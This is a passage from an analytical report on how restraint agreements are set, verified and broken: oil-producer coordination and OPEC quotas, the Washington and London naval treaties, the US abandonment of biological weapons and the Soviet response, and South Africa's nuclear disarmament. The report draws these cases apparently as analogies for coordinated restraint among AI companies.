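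Bloomberg Law's *FTC Tosses Orders Against Exxon, Chevron Board Appointments* (2025) reports that Sheffield denied colluding with OPEC, as did John Hess, another oil company head whom the FTC had kept off Chevron's board on similar grounds. Sheffield sued the FTC in January 2025. Two commissioners had dissented from the order keeping him off Exxon's board, arguing that Exxon and Pioneer together had far too small a share of the world market to make coordination likely. In July 2025, the FTC, by then under a Republican majority, rejected Sheffield's petition because he was not a party to the order, but set the order aside with Exxon's consent. In *Oil CEOs Get Their Revenge on Biden's Antitrust Enforcers* (Morenne and Michaels, 2025), Sheffield said he no longer wanted the seat and accused Exxon of signing a "rushed, baseless and illegal order".

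The orders ended without a trial of the allegation. Pioneer's slow growth does not show whether the allegation was true, because the company could have grown just as slowly by following its shareholders' wishes, without any agreement. Some of Sheffield's conduct was open lobbying. In 2020 Pioneer asked the Texas oil regulator to order every producer in the state to cut output, which the regulator has the power to do. Competitors who privately agree to cut output usually break the law, and AI companies that agreed to slow down together could face the same charge. A company that wants its rivals to believe in its restraint has to tell them about it, and the more directly it tells them, the more the message resembles an offer to collude.

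### How OPEC sets and checks its quotas

OPEC's members are governments, which can agree openly on how much to pump. They have set quotas since 1982, and since 2016 they have coordinated with Russia and other producers in a group called OPEC+. Ministers negotiate a total and divide it up, usually by applying cuts to a baseline for each country. A higher baseline means a higher quota, so every government has reason to exaggerate what it could produce. During the 1980s several members sharply raised their declared oil reserves, which were then a possible basis for quotas.

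OPEC+ tried to settle the baselines by hiring outside consultants for its first review of every member's capacity, which it planned to use to set targets for 2027. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, report that the preliminary findings put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq argued that this was too low and warned that it might leave the group if its quota did not rise. Kazakhstan also disputed its own figure. On 29 November 2026 the group postponed using the findings until June 2027, unless market conditions allow an earlier decision.

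OPEC checks whether members keep to their quotas by averaging monthly output estimates from "secondary sources". These are trade publications and consultancies that track tankers, pipelines and refineries. Members therefore cannot hide overproduction simply by underreporting their output, but together they decide which sources OPEC uses. They dropped the International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries, in 2022 and the US Energy Information Administration in 2025.

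Estimates of a country's oil output can differ by as much as the quota breach they are supposed to detect. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) gives two figures for crude output in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in September 2026. OPEC's secondary sources put it at 3.917 million barrels a day, about 470,000 above the quota the country would have had as a member. The IEA's estimate was 4.4 million, 483,000 higher. The state oil company said the data were wrong but offered none of its own. Quotas also cover only crude oil, so a country can obey them while producing more condensate, a very light oil that comes up with natural gas. Counting condensate and other liquids, the IEA put the UAE's September output at 5.3 million barrels a day.

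### Whether the quotas restrained anyone

In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC's main members together exceeded their quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009, by about 10% on average. He also found that OPEC membership was not associated with lower output once he accounted for other influences. In a summary of his argument that Levi published in *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan says there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel.

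Michael Levi had criticised the tests in an earlier post for the Council on Foreign Relations. Ministers who expect cheating can set quotas lower to allow for it, so a group that always exceeds its quotas may still be producing what it intended. Countries may also join OPEC when their output is about to grow and leave when it is about to shrink. If so, joining could slow a country's output growth without the effect showing up in a before-and-after comparison.

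The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, sides with Colgan, calling OPEC more a political club than an effective cartel. It notes that over three decades output in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE was about as volatile as in the United States, where no cartel sets output. This is weak evidence, because a country can hold its output steady at a level far below capacity.

Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017), in *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, looked at costs instead of quotas. In a competitive market, producers with the cheapest oil would pump the most, and much of the cheapest oil is in the Persian Gulf. Using data on the world market from 1970 to 2014, the economists estimated that OPEC's market power had shifted production to more expensive oil, adding $105 billion to $163 billion in costs. That was 14% to 22% of the waste they found, so most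 of it had other causes. Still, this shift is hard to explain if OPEC's members simply pumped as much as they profitably could.

The findings of Colgan and of Asker and colleagues are easier to reconcile if large and small members behave differently. Suppose an extra 100,000 barrels a day lowers the world price from $80 to $79. A country selling 1 million barrels a day would raise its daily income from $80 million to $86.9 million by adding them. A country selling 10 million would see its daily income fall from $800 million to $797.9 million. Saudi Arabia can therefore have reason to hold back with or without an agreement, while a small member will usually want to cheat unless someone penalizes it for doing so.

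### Saudi Arabia's price wars

In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia tried to support the price of oil by cutting its output as other OPEC members exceeded their quotas and new oil arrived from the North Sea. Its production fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to roughly 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. Saudi Arabia then stopped holding back output and won back customers by tying the price of its crude to what refiners earned from it, which guaranteed them a profit. Its output roughly doubled, and by the middle of 1986 oil prices had fallen from around $27 a barrel to nearer $12. In December 1986 OPEC members agreed on new quotas.

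At those round figures, Saudi Arabia's oil income fell only from about $68 million to $60 million a day, because it was selling twice as much. A member already pumping at full capacity lost more than half its income. Dixit would have accepted this kind of spare capacity as a believable threat, since Saudi Arabia had little to lose by using it. Historians still debate how far the Saudis meant to punish cheats and how far they wanted their market share back.

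The second price war was much shorter. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, Russia refused to join a further round of cuts. Saudi Arabia offered steep discounts and announced that it would supply more than 12 million barrels a day. The international price fell by more than half within the month, and on 12 April OPEC+ agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, more than ever before. The collapse in demand would have pushed the price down even without the Saudis, so the quick agreement is weak evidence of how well such a threat works in ordinary times.

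After 2020 OPEC+ also asked members that had produced too much to make up for it with equal cuts later. A country that exceeds its quota by 100,000 barrels a day for six months owes about 18 million barrels in later cuts. It keeps the income in the meantime, so the penalty is like repaying a loan. A government can also delay the cuts by submitting a new schedule, as Iraq and Kazakhstan did repeatedly. In 2025 Kazakhstan's output rose as Chevron and its partners expanded the Tengiz oil field, and the government said it could not order the foreign companies to cut. Saudi Arabia and its partners began raising their own output faster that spring, which many traders took as a warning to members that were cheating.

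### The war and the UAE's departure

OPEC+ quotas had little effect on output by late 2026. MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reports that most of the group's Gulf members were pumping well below their targets because the war had disrupted their exports. Business Standard's *Opec+ to keep oil production quotas unchanged in early 2027, say delegates* (2026) reports that most OPEC+ members were already producing close to their maximum. Output limited by war or capacity is not deliberate restraint, and extra cuts to make up for past cheating have little effect on a country that cannot reach its target. The group had left targets unchanged since September, and the international price was $90.84 a barrel two days before the November meeting, according to the Associated Press' *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026).

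The UAE announced in April 2026 that it would leave OPEC on 1 May, after 59 years as a member. Several members had left before, including Qatar in 2019 and Angola at the start of 2024 after a dispute over its quota, but the UAE was a far larger loss. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit*, traces the decision to years of growing tension. The government said it wanted to prioritise expanding its capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. The departure could reduce OPEC's share of world crude output from 35% to 31%, according to EIA data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

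By September the UAE was pumping 15% more crude than in February. Analysts quoted by MarineLink disagree about why. Rahul Choudhary of the consultancy Rystad Energy said leaving had clearly helped. Richard Bronze of Energy Aspects gave more weight to the country's willingness to risk restarting exports early. An increase during a war is a poor test of how much output the quota had been holding back. A better test will come when the Gulf's other producers can export freely again.

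### What it took to weaken the restraint

Shareholders enforced restraint for longer than OPEC did. By late 2026, they had been pressing large shale companies to hold back for about six years, even when oil reached $103 a barrel in 2022 and $115 in 2026. The pressure was weaker on small producers, most of which were ready to drill more when oil cost about $95. Large companies have shown no comparable threshold, though they might respond to a high price that they expected to last. This restraint did not require an agreement among companies, because each company's investors wanted cash regardless of what other companies did. If investors came to prefer growth again, as they did in the 2010s, they could push companies to expand.

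OPEC publishes production estimates every month, so members learned of overproduction soon after it began, but they usually did nothing about it. In the years Colgan studied, members exceeded their quotas almost continuously while oil ranged from about $10 to more than $140 a barrel, so compliance did not break down at any particular price. The large price wars brought members back to negotiations, after about a year in 1986 and within weeks in 2020, but did not end the cheating. They also required Saudi Arabia to have oil that it could pump and ship at will. When the UAE announced that it was leaving, the war had disrupted exports through Hormuz and oil was scarce, so Saudi Arabia had little means of punishing the UAE.

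## The naval limits of 1922 to 1936

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap most of the battleships they were building and to start almost no new ones for ten years. France and Italy also signed, with lower limits. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships, and both treaties ran until the end of 1936. Like OPEC's quotas, these were open agreements between governments, but it is much harder to build an extra battleship unnoticed than to produce extra oil.

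### Why three countries stopped building

All three countries ended the First World War with plans to build more capital ships, the treaty's term for battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history. Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet built around eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain was planning eight capital ships.

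Britain, Japan and the United States accepted naval limits in large part to save money. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of treaties between the world wars, concludes that economic self-interest mattered at least as much as the wish for peace. The First World War had drained Britain, and Japan lacked the resources to keep up with the other two. The United States could have outbuilt both, but neither its leaders nor its voters wanted to. The American decision therefore best fits the strict sense of restraint, and the Japanese decision fits it least.

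President Warren Harding first wanted to finish the building programme, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. He changed course after Senator William Borah tried to cut the navy's funding and won wide support for a disarmament conference. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, reports that Harding planned to talk sweetly to the other powers first. If they refused, he would tell them, "God damn you, it's a race!" The threat was somewhat credible because the United States already had ships half-built, although Congress might not have funded it.

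Japan's admirals wanted 70% of the American tonnage, the least they thought they needed to win a war in the Pacific. The American proposal gave them 60%. The gap was 52,500 tons under the American limit of 525,000, or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty would allow. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also shrink the American fleet. He accepted 60% in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. Without new forward bases for supplies and repairs, an American fleet would reach Japanese waters weaker.

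American negotiators knew how far Japan would compromise because a small codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley was reading its telegrams. On 2 December 1921 the bureau decoded a four-day-old message from Tokyo that authorised Japan's delegates to accept 60% if pressed. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, kept pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* treats the telegram as decisive. Dingman gives it less weight, because the decoded cables confirmed what the press was already reporting from Tokyo. At most, the codebreakers helped the Americans win the last ten percentage points.

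### What the treaty required

The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) lists every capital ship each country could keep. The totals below are in tons of 2,240 pounds.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Limit on aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
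| Capital ships kept at first | 18 | 22 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Britain began above its limit, with 580,450 tons, because many of its ships were older and smaller. A replacement schedule would have brought the three largest fleets to 15, 15 and 9 modern ships by 1942. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches.

No country could start a capital ship until November 1931, with a few exceptions. Britain could build two immediately, and the United States could finish two that were under construction. Britain and the United States got these exceptions partly in return for letting Japan keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Japanese schoolchildren had helped to pay for. France and Italy could start replacements from 1927.

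Any of the five signatories could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, though the treaty would stay in force until at least the end of 1936. Each country was therefore bound only as long as the other four stayed in.

### Scrapping as a costly act

The treaty required each navy to make its condemned ships useless for war within six months by removing the guns, ammunition, radios and either the side armour or the engines. Within eighteen months the navy had to sink them or break them up, except for one ship per country that it could turn into a target. If the three powers had only promised to stop work, the unfinished hulls would have stayed in the yards and work could have resumed within days.

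Hughes had opened the conference by proposing to scrap 846,000 tons of American ships, 583,000 British and 449,000 Japanese, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). These totals overstate the sacrifice, because many of the ships were obsolete. The final treaty required the United States to scrap 28 ships at once, of which 15 were 13 to 20 years old. The other 13 were unfinished, and they were the real loss. One of these, the battleship *Washington*, was afloat and about three-quarters complete when work stopped. The navy sank it as a target in November 1924.

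Scrapping unfinished ships was a costly signal, and it also lengthened breakout time, the time a country would need to build past the limits. With the unfinished *Washington* in a yard, the United States could have had another battleship within about a year. After the ship was sunk, the country would have had to start a new one from the keel. The treaty made one large exception to save money, allowing each country to convert two hulls it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* all began as capital ships.

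### Checking without inspectors

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found no sign that the negotiators had even considered a body of inspectors. The signatories promised to tell one another when they authorised, began and completed each replacement ship, and to give its tonnage and main dimensions. Beyond that, they relied on naval attachés, the naval officers posted to embassies.

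This was enough for counting battleships. A battleship needed a slipway more than 200 metres long, thousands of workers and a large sum in the naval budget. The treaty's timetable allowed three years from laying the keel to completion, and Britain's two new ships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, took nearly five. Even if rivals had taken a year to notice an illegal keel, they would have had at least two years to respond before the ship could fight. In the race model set out earlier, cheating brings an advantage as soon as it begins, but an illegal battleship would have brought none until long after its construction had become obvious.

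Japan's departure shows how long it took to build beyond the treaty's limits. Japan gave notice in December 1934 but did not lay down its first new battleship, *Yamato*, until November 1937, after the treaty had expired. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after the notice.

Fortifications were harder to check. Japan governed a large group of Pacific islands under a League of Nations mandate and let in only a few foreign civilians and no naval observers. American officers had at first scorned inspection, but came to want it because they suspected that Japan was secretly fortifying the islands. The 1968 study found no support for this in Japanese records, but the suspicion encouraged American officials to believe that Japan would not honour any treaty.

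### How navies understated tonnage

Attachés could count ships but could not weigh them to check compliance with the treaty, which limited "standard displacement", the weight of a fully equipped ship without fuel or the reserve water for its boilers. The treaty excluded these to avoid penalising navies that had to sail long distances. But the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) notes that no ship was ever in this condition. An observer who could judge how deep a ship sat in the water still had to guess how much fuel was aboard.

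Several navies used this uncertainty, and France broke a limit openly.

| Ships | Limit or declared size, in tons | Actual size, in tons |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers | 10,000 each | Well over 11,000 each |
| Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers | 10,000 each, declared as 8,500 | About 11,000 each |
| Italy's *Littorio*-class battleships | 35,000 each | Over 40,000 each |
| America's *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 33,000 each | About 36,000 each |
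| France's new battleships by late 1935 | 70,000 in total | 88,000 in total |

The American case was an argument over the wording of the treaty, which let navies add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when they rebuilt existing ships. The United States applied this allowance to ships it was converting into carriers. Britain also got round the definition of tonnage, by filling part of *Nelson*'s torpedo protection with water that was classed as a boiler reserve and therefore excluded.

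France exceeded its tonnage limit by laying down the battleship *Richelieu* in 1935, and added another 35,000 tons the next year. It could not have hidden the extra ships, so it had to justify them when Britain objected. France replied that Britain had just signed a naval agreement with Germany that undid the limits imposed at Versailles.

Secret excess weight brought a smaller advantage. If a navy understates the weight of twelve cruisers by 1,500 tons each, it gains 18,000 tons, less than the weight of two cruisers. Each ship is better armed or protected than rivals expect, but the number of ships is the same.

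The 1968 study concluded that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties, but the Italian and Japanese cruisers are counterexamples. It also found that treaties with elaborate inspection, above all Versailles, were violated more than treaties without it. It attributed this to the victors having imposed Versailles on Germany, whereas the naval powers had negotiated their own limits. Inspectors also find violations that would otherwise go unrecorded, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether inspection improves compliance.

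### The move into cruisers

Hughes had wanted to limit smaller warships in the same proportions as battleships. Britain refused because it wanted many cruisers to protect the empire's trade, and France wanted a large submarine force. The treaty therefore set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and its guns to a calibre of 8 inches.

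The maximum quickly became the normal size for a new cruiser. Japan laid down 12 heavy cruisers between 1922 and 1928, and Britain laid down 15 between 1924 and 1928. The British ships totalled 146,800 tons, about as much as four of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. The United States followed later. Its navy asked for 10,000-ton cruisers in 1925, and Congress authorised eight but at first paid for only two.

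This substitution was large, but it replaced only part of what the powers had given up. Japan's six unfinished capital ships would have displaced about 240,000 tons in total, while its 12 heavy cruisers displaced 108,400. No cruiser could survive a gun battle with a battleship. Navies also exploited the definition of an aircraft carrier, which covered only ships above 10,000 tons. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to be lighter than that so it would not count towards the limit, but the ship proved too small, and its displacement later rose above 10,000 tons.

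Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers but failed to agree. Britain insisted on keeping 70 cruisers, the Americans wanted equality with Britain, and the Japanese wanted a better ratio than they had accepted for battleships. In 1930, after the stock market crash had made savings urgent, the powers met in London and agreed on limits for almost every type of warship.

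| Limits in the London treaty, in tons | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Japan's total was 69.75% of the American total, which let its government tell the navy that it had nearly secured 70%. But Japan was allowed only 60% in heavy cruisers, the type both navies considered essential. To make this acceptable to Japan, the United States agreed to delay its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so that Japan would still have 72.2% of the American strength in 1935.

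The London treaty also extended the ban on new battleships. The signatories gave up the right to lay down replacements from 1931 to 1936, apart from some tonnage that France and Italy had not yet used (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The Washington timetable would have let Britain and the United States start ten replacements each in those years.

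France and Italy did not accept the new limits on smaller ships, and the treaty did not limit ships under 600 tons. Japan and Italy responded by building small, heavily armed torpedo boats. Japan's *Tomozuru* carried so much weaponry for its size that it capsized in a storm in 1934.

### How the limits ended

The London treaty split Japan's government. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's support to get it approved over the objections of the navy's chief of staff, Katō Kanji. Soon afterwards a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who later died of the wound. In the following years, Katō's faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts, and the navy came to see the ratio as a mark of inferiority. Japan also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations.

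The limits were also about to become less favourable to Japan. Through the 1920s the United States had built far less than the treaties allowed, so Japan's fleet was stronger relative to the American fleet than the agreed ratio implied. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt set aside nearly $250 million for warships, and a year later Congress approved more than a hundred new ships. Japan's heavy cruiser strength would have fallen back towards 60% of America's by 1938. Spending on warships had also become more attractive to all three governments. In the 1920s they expected budget cuts to bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they had found that spending could revive a depressed economy.

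Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. At a second London conference it demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies, and its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936 when Britain and the United States refused. Those two countries and France then signed a treaty that limited the size of individual ships but not the size of fleets. It capped new cruisers at 8,000 tons, according to Naval Gazing (2019), but let the signatories exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty did so first. In 1938 they used this clause to raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. By then Japan refused to say what it was building, and the builders of *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons, hid the ship behind screens.

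### Restraint, or a record of what states could afford?

According to Dingman, historians now generally agree that the treaties reduced defence spending and eased relations for a time. They disagree more about how much the treaties restrained navies. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, argued in 1927 that reason and each country's economic situation were the real limits on navies. On this view, the treaties recorded decisions that tight budgets would have forced anyway. The number of new capital ships is a first test of this view.

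| Capital ships | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished or planned ships named or counted in the treaty | 15 | 4 | 6, plus 8 not begun |
| Laid down, 1922 to 1936 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Laid down, 1937 to the attack on Pearl Harbor | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The drop in battleship building after 1921 fits either explanation, since budgets fell at the same time. Cruisers help to separate the two, because until 1930 only money and politics limited their number. Britain and Japan built many cruisers, so they could still pay for large warships, and lack of money alone cannot explain why they built so few battleships. Britain also laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the limits expired. Some of this later building was a response to new threats from Germany and Japan, but the date suggests that the treaty was still restraining Britain when it expired.

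Churchill's argument fits the United States better. Congress was slow to pay even for cruisers that no treaty limited, so it might well have cancelled several of the unfinished battleships even without a treaty. It would probably have completed those that were nearly ready, such as the *Washington*. A race was also possible. According to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, the three powers would have competed in battleships by the mid-1920s without a treaty. Japan would have run out of money first and had to choose between accepting a lesser navy and going to war.

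Critics have argued that the treaties left the democracies weaker. Samuel Eliot Morison, the admiral who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency counters in its study that the United States chose to stay below its treaty limits for years, and that the gap might have been wider without limits on Japan. The freeze on fortifications ended in 1936, but in 1939 the House of Representatives still refused to fund improvements to the harbour at Guam. According to StrategyPage's review of John Jordan's *Warships after Washington*, Jordan does not think the treaty was disastrous for any signatory.

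The charge is more convincing for Britain. Its older battleships had to face newer German and Italian ones, and years without orders had shrunk the industry that made heavy guns and armour. When Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, it had to buy some of its armour plate from Czechoslovakia. The treaty had lengthened breakout time for every country that obeyed it, including those that later needed to rearm quickly.

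## Weapons programmes given up by the United States and South Africa

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and South Africa gave up nuclear weapons twenty years later. No treaty required this of either government, and neither waited for a rival to do the same. The South African decision was much easier for outsiders to check, because enriching uranium takes years in a large plant and inspectors can compare what went in with what came out. It is harder to verify that a country has given up biological weapons, since a laboratory can regrow a germ culture from a single vial.

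### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing biological weapons and keep only defensive work, such as vaccine research. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had consulted the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against such weapons. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), the National Security Council had then agreed overwhelmingly that the country did not need biological weapons.

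American officials had practical reasons to agree. They already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and commanders had little confidence in germs, which act slowly and unpredictably. Biological weapons are also cheap, so they would help poor countries more than one with a nuclear arsenal, and the United States stood to gain if nobody had them. The announcement also helped answer public anger over the army's use of chemicals in Vietnam. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. They probably did not see it as a great sacrifice.

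Ending the biological weapons programme was still restraint in the strict sense, because the United States had a working programme and the money to continue it. According to Leitenberg's (2014) written testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Part of Fort Detrick, the programme's centre in Maryland, became a cancer research laboratory.

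No Soviet inspector watched any of this, and even Nixon's government did not fully know whether its agencies had obeyed. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin it should have destroyed. The amount was too small to matter militarily, but it had gone unreported for five years.

### A treaty without inspections

Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, when it began to negotiate a text with the United States. According to Leitenberg, the two countries dropped a ban on research and a provision for on-site verification from the British draft. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

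The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and gave its members nine months to destroy any they had. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, notes that the convention has no formal verification. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where both the Soviet Union and the United States could veto any action.

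The Soviet government generally refused to let foreign inspectors onto its territory, and inspection would have been difficult even with its consent. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory need much of the same equipment, and research on defending against a disease can look like research on spreading it. The United States could accept a treaty despite these problems because it had already decided to give up the weapons.

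### The Soviet expansion

Leitenberg reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in 1973. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other parts. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites.

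At least seven or eight of these were reserve factories, which could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. They gave the Soviet Union a short breakout time without a large stockpile, so inspectors who found every warehouse empty would have learned little about how soon the country could fill them.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Several Western scientists found this plausible, including Meselson, who later led the investigation that disproved it. British and American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons programme but had no convincing account of its size until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in October 1989.

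### Whether Soviet leaders believed Nixon

Soviet leaders may have expanded their programme because they thought Nixon was lying and believed they were keeping up with a secret American one. Or they may have believed him and seen a chance to get ahead of a rival that had stopped. Inspecting American laboratories might have changed their decision in the first case, but not in the second.

The American government had given the Soviets reason to doubt that it had ended its offensive biological programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that the United States was secretly continuing the programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year.

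Leitenberg calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish" but concludes from interviews with former officials and scientists that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the convention. Soviet leaders' documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the false reports, so they do not help answer the question. He adds that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a somewhat different finding in the history Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas. In its account, Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same.

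These findings are compatible if the false reports influenced particular projects but not the decision to expand. The evidence about that decision is thin because it comes from what people recalled long afterwards. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. But Alibek joined the programme only in 1975, and the leadership may not have believed what managers told the scientists.

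The programme's history is better evidence that it was not mainly a reply to the Americans. According to Leitenberg, it began in 1928, when no other country had such a programme. Its weapons also could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska, so their likely targets were Europe and China.

### Visits that did not settle the matter

Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government about the programme as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Leitenberg cites Soviet documents proving that he knew about it. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Soviet officials decided to keep concealing the programme even after Pasechnik defected.

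Gorbachev agreed to visits, and in January 1991 a joint American and British team went to four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had described. The two sides had spent months negotiating which sites the team would see and for how long, and this gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of parts of the main research building.

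A Soviet team went to the United States in December 1991. Alibek, a well-placed sceptic on the team, later said that what he saw convinced him there was no American weapons programme. He resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States in 1992. The Soviet programme continued after the visit.

Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. The officials who had run it stayed in their posts, and more defectors reported that the work was continuing. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their sites to one another, including Russia's military laboratories. The three countries exchanged visits to civilian sites, but Russian negotiators stalled over the military ones until the talks ended in 1996.

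Foreign funding was more effective. The United States and the European Union helped pay to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, which gave them access and let them confirm that the sites had moved to civilian work. The defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia has an offensive programme.

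Between 1995 and 2001, the convention's members tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. A few weeks later, the New York Times reported that the American government had been doing secret defensive research close to the limits of the convention. Diplomats said the government had left this work out of its annual declarations under the convention.

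### Why South Africa dismantled its bombs

South Africa's white minority government decided in 1974 to build a small nuclear arsenal. It feared the Soviet Union and its allies in the region, especially after Cuban troops arrived in neighbouring Angola, and it had no powerful ally to protect it. In 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Under American pressure South Africa pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives, but its leaders never meant to keep this promise. By November 1989 the country had six bombs and the material for a seventh.

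F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, decided almost at once to dismantle South Africa's nuclear weapons. By then Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, and sanctions were damaging the economy. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of South Africa's response to foreign pressure, gives most weight to the coming end of apartheid. White leaders expected to lose power and did not want a black majority government to inherit the weapons.

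In February 1990 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the bombs, and the plant that had supplied their uranium closed. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, promising to have no nuclear weapons. By 6 September all the enriched uranium had been melted down and returned to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. On 16 September South Africa signed an agreement letting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material.

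De Klerk meant to hide that the bombs had ever existed. In November 1989 his officials discussed whether they could also hide that South Africa had enriched uranium to the level needed for weapons. They concluded that inspectors would detect traces even after a three-year clean-up, and advised admitting to the uranium while denying the bombs. De Klerk agreed. The prospect of inspections therefore made the government more honest about the uranium in its declaration, before any inspector had arrived.

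### Testing whether the declaration was complete

The IAEA distinguishes between the correctness and completeness of a state's declaration. A declaration is correct if everything it lists is in the stated place and amount, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by counting, weighing and sampling. Completeness is harder to test because an omitted item will not be in any of the places listed.

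South Africa submitted its first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1991, listing several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A small pilot enrichment plant had produced this uranium from 1978 to 1989, and a larger enrichment plant made fuel for power stations. The agency had never inspected either plant while South Africa was building its arsenal.

The inspectors began with the operating records. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) explains that South Africa first offered the pilot plant's, which the inspectors considered insufficient. They also obtained accounting records for both plants, figures on electricity use since 1980 and the history of uranium imports. The agency required states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s, and without them the inspectors could not have reconstructed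 what the plants had produced.

To check whether the records had been forged, the inspectors had the FBI and agencies in other countries date samples of the paper and ink. All of them confirmed the dates. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews published by the American government laboratory PNNL, one inspector recalls that he recognised the habits of individual clerks in the documents and doubted that anyone could have faked them.

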